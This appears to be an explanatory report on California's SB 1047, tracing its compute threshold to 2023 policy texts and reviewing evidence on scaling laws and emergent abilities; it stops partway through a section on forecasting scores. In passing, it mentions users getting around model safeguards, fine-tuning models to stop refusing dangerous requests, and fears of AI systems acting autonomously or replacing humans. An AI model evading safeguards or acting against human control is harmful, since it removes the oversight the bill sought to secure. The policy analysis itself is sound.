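# California's SB 1047 and the argument that larger AI models would become dangerous

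## What SB 1047 proposed and the argument behind it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure. Both houses of the state legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

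The bill's author said that no model in existence that spring was large enough to fall under it. The case for the bill was that developers were using more and more computing power to train models, that more computing power made models more capable, and that future models might be able to cause or enable a catastrophe. This is the scaling argument, and most of the dispute over SB 1047 was about one part of it or another.

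### The bill and its passage

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. In California, outside groups can also "sponsor" a bill, which usually means they help draft it and lobby for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led AI policy group.

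The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its final text, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some very large modifications of those models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol with a procedure for testing the model. The developer could not then release the model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or $500 million of damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance each year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general, who could sue, and they could not retaliate against employees who took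 concerns to the state. Firms that rent out big computing clusters would have to ask whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill also called for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature provided funding.

The bill took a little under eight months to go from introduction to veto.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | |
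| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
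| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 9 | The bill goes to the governor | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

The Assembly count comes from that chamber's official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members on each side by name. It is a better source than the news site CalMatters (2024), which reported 48–15 the day after the vote. The Senate dates and counts come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a tracker's copy of the bill's history that cites a journal page for each floor vote. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill, printed the same three floor counts in its record of the session.

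Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though Senator Scott Wiener had amended it over the summer in response to industry criticism. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions: the original, ten amended drafts and the final one. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

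### Training compute, frontier models and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input (say, a question) into an output (an answer). To train the model, a computer runs an example through it, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each step is arithmetic, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done during training.

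The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The bill used both FLOP counts, which measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. To count as a "computing cluster" under the bill, a set of machines needed a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running constantly at its maximum, would perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in just under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training takes a good deal longer.

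Wiener put the largest models of early 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, and the bill's threshold was ten times that, 10^26. People in the field call models at or near the highest capability of their time frontier models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra as examples, and its staff judged that only a handful of organizations could reach the bill's threshold. The models that count as frontier change over time, while 10^26 is a fixed number. A model of GPT-4's class was at the frontier in April 2024 and is far behind it now.

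Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The developer, or anyone else with the weights, adjusts them using new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A company might fine-tune a general model on medical records to make it better at clinical questions, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Because others could change a model in this way after its developer had finished it, the bill's April draft counted a dangerous ability even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

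### The argument in six premises

Wiener's own version of the scaling argument takes up two short paragraphs of the April analysis. He was answering a narrow question, why 10^26, but the answer contains most of the case for the bill. It comes to four premises:

1. The average performance of AI models is "predictably related" to how much compute went into training them.
2. Developers are going to train models with more compute than anyone has used so far.
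3. The models of early 2024 do not have hazardous capabilities, but they show "warning signs" that substantially larger models may have them.
4. Beyond 10^26 FLOP, it is therefore sensible to require tests for such capabilities before a developer deploys a model.

The bill also needed two premises that the statement leaves implicit:

5. The developer is the right party to hold liable.
6. The law should act before the harm happens.

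The opening claim is about average performance. Performance on any one task also tends to rise with compute, Wiener wrote, "but with less predictability". The harms the bill was meant to prevent all involve particular tasks or clusters of tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the control system of a power grid. The argument is therefore best supported for overall performance, while the danger depends on performance at specific tasks, which is harder to forecast.

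If nobody can predict which abilities a training run ten times larger will produce, that weakens a prediction of catastrophe but supports a testing requirement, because someone has to test the model to find out. Wiener makes this argument in his statement, saying that without testing, "it is impossible to rule out" that the next generation of models will have hazardous capabilities.

Nearly any new technology has dangers that are "impossible to rule out", so the argument needs some positive reason for suspicion. The warning signs are supposed to supply it. The statement attributes them to safety testing by AI developers and independent auditors, but it names no test, model or result. The April draft is clearer about the dangers these signs were supposed to point to. It defined a hazardous capability as one that could be used for mass-casualty weapons, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure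 causing at least $500 million in damage, for autonomous conduct by a model that did as much damage and would be a crime if a human did it, or for something comparably severe. The model also had to make the harm significantly easier to cause than it would be without the model.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that such scenarios had "no basis in reality". The committee's staff replied that leading researchers and the heads of the AI companies had publicly said otherwise. This is a fair answer to the charge that the bill's supporters had imagined the danger, but it relies on expert opinion and does not show what the tests of 2024 had found.

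The claim that training runs would grow got almost no argument. Wiener wrote of the moment when training compute "moves beyond 10^26 FLOP", as though that were only a matter of time. His opponents made a similar assumption. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that thresholds of this kind would be obsolete within a year, which makes sense only if the technology is moving fast, through either bigger runs or better results from small ones.

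The statement's reason for choosing 10^26 FLOP is that no model had yet been trained with that much compute, not that models become dangerous at that point. The figure also matched the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, above which developers had to report to the federal government, so companies would not have had to learn a second one. The coalition thought the approach mistaken because it equated size with risk, when a small malicious model might do more damage than a large responsible one. This objection is compatible with the first three premises, since one can believe that scale brings danger and still doubt that counting operations is a good way to identify dangerous models.

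### What the statement asks for

Wiener's argument is modest. He says that larger models "may" possess hazardous capabilities, that there is a "chance" the next generation will, and that testing is "prudent and reasonable". He does not say that a model above the threshold would be dangerous or that a catastrophe was coming. The legislature was just as careful in the final text. It wrote in its findings that future AI, if not under proper human control, "may also have the potential" to create novel threats, and it did not name training compute as the cause.

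Much of the material around the statement was more alarming. The same committee analysis quotes the 2023 open letter, signed by prominent researchers and company heads, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still accept all four premises of Wiener's argument, because the least severe harm he had in mind was a bad cyberattack.

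SB 1047 required more than tests. It prohibited developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained, and it exposed them to lawsuits. The modest argument that larger models may be dangerous and should therefore be tested is not enough to justify these provisions. A legislature could accept that argument and have a public laboratory do the testing, or put all the liability on whoever misuses the model.

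The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it decides how large a model to train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. Chamber of Progress objected that developers would be held responsible for "subsequent third parties who make use of the model". The staff analysis lists, among existing California laws, a general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Much of the dispute over liability is about how far that rule already applied to AI developers.

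The California Senate Judiciary Committee's case for acting early relied on a report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre argued that AI moves faster than lawmaking, that nobody can reliably predict how capable a new system will be at a given task, and that models spread quickly once they exist. He concluded that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

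The early draft of SB 1047 asked developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that they could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. According to the April hearing papers, the industry coalition called this a catch-22, because a company could not test a model before training it and could not train it before showing it was safe. The staff replied that the coalition had misread the text, which only required developers to determine whether they could make the finding. Those that could not, which the staff expected to be most developers, could still train the model once they had put the required protections in place, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite them. Later drafts dropped the determination and relied on reasonable care.

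A single harmless model trained with 10^27 FLOP would not refute Wiener's argument, because he never said that every large model would be dangerous. The argument would be weakened if performance stopped rising with training compute, if training runs stopped growing, if dangerous abilities failed to appear as models improved, or if those abilities appeared just as often in models far below the bill's compute threshold.

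## How the argument from capability trends reached the legislature

The scaling argument was about four years old when Wiener made it in Sacramento. It started as a finding that a model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as developers use more computing power to train it. Other people added the claims about danger and law, mostly during 2023.

The finding appeared in a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues who later founded Anthropic. The paper was on scaling laws, the formulas that describe this regularity. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan, who became a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, called the paper probably the strongest technical signal of its time. The paper and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, convinced him and others who later joined the administration that computing power was central to AI.

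US officials first acted on this idea in 2022, when they restricted sales of advanced chips to China to keep a lead over a rival. In public, they defended the controls by pointing to uses such as nuclear weapons work, for which the chips mattered whether or not AI became very powerful. The US government was therefore already restricting access to computing power before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but people could support the controls without thinking American models were dangerous.

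### The letters and testimony of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

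The letter set a limit based on how powerful a model was, regardless of its use, and placed it just above the best model then on the market. SB 1047 would do the same, but the letter did not specify a number of operations. It quoted OpenAI's statement that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models, and said that point had come. It also raised a broader set of concerns than the bill: propaganda, lost jobs, and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The passage that California's legislators later read does not mention bioweapons or attacks on power grids, which were the core of SB 1047.

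Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that May. In his written testimony he called it "vital" that companies working on the most powerful models follow safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before its release, and had asked outside experts to look for problems, including information that could help spread weapons. His testimony made testing before release look like a reasonable thing for a legislature to require, since the best-known company in the field said it already did this.

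Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement made the idea of an AI catastrophe more respectable, but it did not explain how AI could cause extinction, so people could sign it without believing that scale was the cause or that the next generation of models would be the dangerous one.

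In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. These commitments were close to the duties later proposed in SB 1047, but the companies could drop them.

### "Frontier AI Regulation"

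*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published the same month, combined these arguments into a case for regulating a class of models before anyone had shown that any of them was dangerous. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. According to a note in the paper, not every author endorsed every claim.

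Their main argument was that a developer can't be sure what abilities its model has, and that nobody can test for all of them. A model's overall performance, measured by its error in training, had improved smoothly as developers added compute and data, but particular abilities had sometimes appeared quite suddenly, among them modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledged that other researchers disputed this. They also pointed out that a finished model can gain abilities later, when someone fine-tunes it, connects it to tools or finds a better way to word a request.

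Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem and described two others. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them. Models also spread; within a week of Meta giving researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to begin during development because, if a dangerous ability appears unexpectedly in a model that is already public, rules on how hospitals or power companies use AI come too late.

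They acknowledged that no existing general-purpose model seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that there was no rigorous method for telling in advance whether a planned one would. They therefore concluded that regulators should assume the next generation could. Wiener's statement of April 2024 has the same structure, including the contrast between predictable average performance and less predictable performance on single tasks. He cited no source, so it is a guess that he drew on their paper, but the similarity would be surprising if he had not.

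Part of what Anderljung and colleagues wrote did not reach the legislature. They listed the assumptions that needed more scrutiny, including whether advanced models would keep requiring resources that only a handful of companies have. They warned that regulation drawing on the companies' expertise might serve the companies' interests. They also discussed licences for developers, which SB 1047 never required.

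### Executive Order 14110 and the number 10^26

Anderljung and colleagues estimated in a footnote that 10^26 FLOP would exceed any training run up to then. In an appendix, they used the same figure as an example of a simple rule, under which any general-purpose model trained with more than that amount would count as potentially dangerous. They liked that the rule was simple and that a developer could apply it before training began, but they made no definite recommendation.

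Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, used the same figure when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also wanted independent safety assessments, comparable to the federal review of rocket launches, and suggested that developers might have to withhold models that failed.

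Alstott's assessment was much more alarming than the July paper's. He told the senators that existing models could help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. His written statement cites no study for this claim, which contradicts Wiener as well as Anderljung and colleagues, who all thought the models of their day were not yet that capable.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, calls this the first "living example" of a compute threshold.

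No public record explains why the White House chose 10^26, but officials did say which models they meant the threshold to cover. One told CIO Dive, a trade news site, that as far as the official knew, it would not cover any system then on the market. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who attended a briefing on the order, said an official had explained that the threshold should exclude current models but probably cover the next generation (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*).

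That explains the threshold's approximate size. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would have fitted the officials' description about as well, and the chosen figure, 10^26, is the round number in that range. None of the official explanations connects the figure to a level of danger.

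The European Union's choice was no more scientific. The 10^25 threshold in its AI Act was reportedly a compromise between camps that wanted 10^24 and 10^26 (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, 2024). GPT-4 would exceed the European threshold but not the American one.

The White House also meant the number to be temporary. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting requirement would cover, and it set 10^26 as the threshold until then. Scharre told Henshall that experts did not know how to write such a definition, and he called compute a "crude proxy" for what policymakers cared about. Wiener's bill then used the temporary threshold as its own starting point. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If Newsom had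 signed SB 1047, California would have kept a threshold that was no longer in federal policy.

### From Washington to Sacramento

Wiener had started before the order came out. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, an intent bill on safety standards for frontier models. An intent bill announces the kind of law a legislature plans to write but binds nobody. SB 1047 followed in February 2024, with binding duties and the order's threshold. Wiener said he acted at the state level because joint action by Congress and the White House looked doubtful.

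SB 1047 went well beyond Biden's order, which had asked companies for information. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a company reported that its model had failed. The California bill set out consequences, with limits on release and provisions for lawsuits.

The April 2024 analysis by the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites nearly all of the 2023 material. The staff quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement to argue that regulation was urgent. They used Altman's testimony and the White House commitments to answer the complaint that the bill was unworkable, arguing that the companies it would regulate had already promised similar safeguards. They also cited the legislature's 2018 endorsement of the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines for AI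 research, one of which says that AI's risks may be catastrophic or existential. California had not required anyone to act on those risks in the years since.

The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, had published the extinction statement. The staff named both organisations in the same document but did not mention the connection between them. The other two co-sponsors had no part in the 2023 texts that the staff relied on. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, wrote in support of SB 1047 but asked for a stricter version, with independent audits and no $500 million minimum for damage. Legislators added the audits, which the committee's staff had also suggested, but kept the $500 million minimum.

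### Scharre's projections

The staff relied on Scharre (2024) for the claim that AI was about to become far more powerful. CNAS had published his report, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, less than three weeks before the hearing. The report extended the past trends in Epoch's data, allowing for limits on money and hardware.

| Quantity | Trend in early 2024 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | Doubling about every 7 months | About 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s |
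| Efficiency of training methods for language models | Doubling every 8 to 9 months | Combined with more compute, about 1 million times GPT-4's "effective compute" in the same period |
| Cost of the largest training runs | Doubling about every 10 months, from tens of millions of dollars for a final run | Growth slows as costs approach tens of billions |
| Cost of training a model of a given capability | Falling quickly | About 0.1% of the original cost after five years |

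Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. If a new technique halves the arithmetic a model needs, the same chips can do the work of twice as many. Scharre's millionfold increase in effective compute is a thousandfold increase in actual computation multiplied by a thousandfold improvement in methods.

A thousandfold increase over Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute would be 2 × 10^28 operations, or 200 times the bill's threshold. The threshold was only five times GPT-4's compute, which is about sixteen months of growth if compute doubles every seven months. Anyone who believed these numbers would expect several companies to cross the threshold soon and then far exceed it.

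The projection depends on its assumptions, which Scharre labelled. His model lengthens the doubling time for costs by a month and a half each year, because no company can double its spending forever, and he called that rate of slowdown arbitrary. He also gave a range of years. CNAS (2024) was less careful in its press release. It promised AI models "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030" in the headline, which turned a projection about an input to training into a claim about what the models can do. A model with a million times the effective compute would have a lower prediction error, but nobody knew what it would be able to do.

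The staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the paragraph in which Scharre called for regulation before harm occurs, but none of these figures. In his next paragraph, Scharre recommended compute as a promising basis for regulation, but added that limiting access to it would probably slow the spread of powerful AI without stopping it, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed.

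By 2025, laws and draft laws well beyond California relied on the same assumption. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft relied on the belief that AI would scale through ever larger training runs, a belief that recent events had undermined.

### Did a small network carry the argument?

Some critics thought the argument had reached lawmakers through too few organisations, with the same ones involved at every stage. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made this complaint about the executive order in a 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. He cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting rules. Open Philanthropy,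 a large funder of work on AI risk, had given RAND $16 million the year before. Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic and on the board of the Horizon Institute, which places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks with Open Philanthropy's money.

Parts of the letter are wrong or irrelevant. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, but its money is linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He also wrote that the order had adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations, but it reduced the most demanding one, a review that could hold back unsafe models, to a duty to report test results. Much of the rest of the letter is about alleged censorship on social media. RAND's spokesman replied that the organisation exists to do research and share it (DailyAI, 2023, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order*).

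The overlap is still real, and it extends to the sources that California used. Open Philanthropy funded Scharre's report. Scharre thanked Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the July 2023 paper, for comments on a draft, and one of that paper's co-authors worked at CNAS. In the summer of 2023, CNAS and CSET ran workshops on how to define frontier AI for regulators, and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. A legislator who treated these documents as independent confirmation of one another would have overestimated the support for their claims.

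The bill's defenders could reply that the warnings also came from outside the think tanks. Hinton and Bengio endorsed SB 1047 in statements that the committee printed. Hinton said that nobody forty years earlier, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would come. The heads of the leading companies had also signed the extinction statement. Their support is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow and from the impression that its product is enormously powerful. But some of the same companies opposed the bill once they faced the prospect of lawsuits under it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had planned it as a barrier to competitors.

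This reply works for the general claim that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which people with very different interests had made in public. It gives much less support to the step from that claim to a compute threshold. Neither the extinction statement nor Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements mention 10^26. That figure went from an example in an appendix to one witness's testimony, then to an executive order and a state bill, and nobody along the way published an argument for setting the threshold there.

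## Does capability rise predictably with training compute?

Wiener's opening premise was that the average performance of AI models is "predictably related" to the compute used to train them. The evidence for this is very strong if performance means prediction error on text, decent if it means scores on broad tests, and poor if it means any single ability. Since late 2024, developers have also learned to make models much better at reasoning without a larger training run of the kind Wiener had in mind, which makes it harder to tell how much of the progress comes from training compute.

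### What a scaling law predicts

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of zero would mean the model had given each of those tokens a probability of 1. No model can achieve this, because the earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next.

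For each token in training, the computer does about two operations per parameter (another word for a weight) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust it. That gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/300 of the threshold in SB 1047.

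*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper that impressed Buchanan and others in Washington, reported that a language model's loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute increased, as long as the other two were not limiting the model. The models tested ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The curve is a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor reduces the loss by a fixed percentage. With the paper's exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Details such as the number of layers barely mattered. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s had looked to new architectures for progress, so it was news that size mattered so much.

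Kaplan and colleagues underestimated how much training data should grow with compute. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The earlier team had judged short training runs by the partial results of longer ones, taken before the learning rate had finished falling, which made short runs look less effective than they were.

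To test this, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The result supported scaling laws, since the team had predicted it from much smaller models. It also complicates Wiener's premise a little, because the two models had equal training compute but clearly unequal ability.

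Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a standard rule. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it is the best choice only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

### From 10^25 to 10^26

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for loss:

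L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives the following estimates of the gain from going from the largest models of early 2024 to the bill's threshold.

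| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Predicted loss | 1.85 | 1.80 |

Training with ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss by about 2.5%. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct next token rises from 15.7% to 16.5%.

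*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in one of the original paper's graphs and found that the formula with the published coefficients did not fit them. DeepMind's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and it later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer. The faulty fit implied an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which was inconsistent with how the team had trained Chinchilla, while the corrected fit gives about 20.

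With the corrected values, increasing compute from 10^25 to 10^26 operations lowers the loss from 1.91 to 1.88, an even smaller drop. The two fits' estimates of the inherent unpredictability of text differ by 0.12, which is more than the extra compute lowers the loss in either fit. Both fits also extrapolate far beyond their data. The largest models in the original data had about 16 billion parameters, and training one on even 500 billion tokens would have taken only about 5 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the bill's threshold.

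The drop of 0.05 in loss is small in absolute terms but looks larger when measured in other ways. Most of the loss is unavoidable, and the extra compute removes 29% of the rest. The gain also accumulates over a long text. On the original fit, the larger model would give a typical 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^20 times higher than the smaller model would.

A legislator can't tell from either comparison what the larger model could do. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with any skill that matters. The formula gives the same loss whether the whole improvement comes from predicting the wording of recipes and sports reports slightly better, or from the small share of tokens where the right continuation depends on knowing chemistry or finding the mistake in a proof.

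### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, some abilities seemed to arrive with little warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and large models had it, and they collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

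The best example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, scored above chance without the redesign they had proposed. The 2020 scores did not improve with model size, so a forecaster at the time might reasonably have concluded that larger models would not help.

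However, the amount of training compute at which an ability appeared varied between models. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much as GPT-3 to do the same three-digit arithmetic. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could make an ability appear at a smaller scale, and they did not claim that any task required a particular scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model has the same independent probability of getting each digit right, its expected score is that probability raised to the fifth power.

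| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, it goes from almost always getting the whole answer wrong to usually getting it right, so researchers who score only whole answers will see a sudden jump.

The three researchers tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the small models got some whole answers right. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. By scoring image models more harshly, they produced apparent emergence there too, where nobody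 had reported it.

Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went too far in concluding that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", because a smooth underlying trend helps with prediction only if someone finds it in advance. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Wei's team had also anticipated much of the argument. They measured loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved while scores stayed near chance, but this did not enable them to predict when the scores would rise sharply.

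For a legislature, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one when a harm requires every step in a sequence to be right, just as a five-digit sum requires every digit to be right. That score does jump. The work by Schaeffer's team gives testers a chance to predict the jump, provided they measure the separate steps and know roughly how many there are.

Some sudden gains in capability appear even when the scoring is continuous. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models of five sizes, with ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. They tracked the probability that a model gave to the right answer on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. If all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the sudden gains, this probability should have risen gradually. Instead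 it stayed close to zero and then rose sharply between one checkpoint saved during training and the next.

The jump came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. When the researchers transplanted those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. Identical models made the jump at very different times, and some of the smallest never made it, but all ten copies of the two largest sizes did. On this evidence, more compute makes an ability more likely and makes it appear earlier, but doesn't determine exactly when. Many small jumps at different times could still add up to the smooth average that scaling laws describe. The largest model in the study had only 410 million parameters, so it is a guess that frontier models learn their harder skills in the same way.

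### Forecasting scores from compute

Developers want to know how good a model will be before they pay for it, so researchers have done a lot of work on predicting test scores from scale. Their results appear to conflict because the studies used different tasks.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Small changes in the set-up could alter the pattern. On one test of common sense, scores changed erratically in one group's experiments and smoothly in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same data.

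Five months later a team at Apple reported much better luck. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

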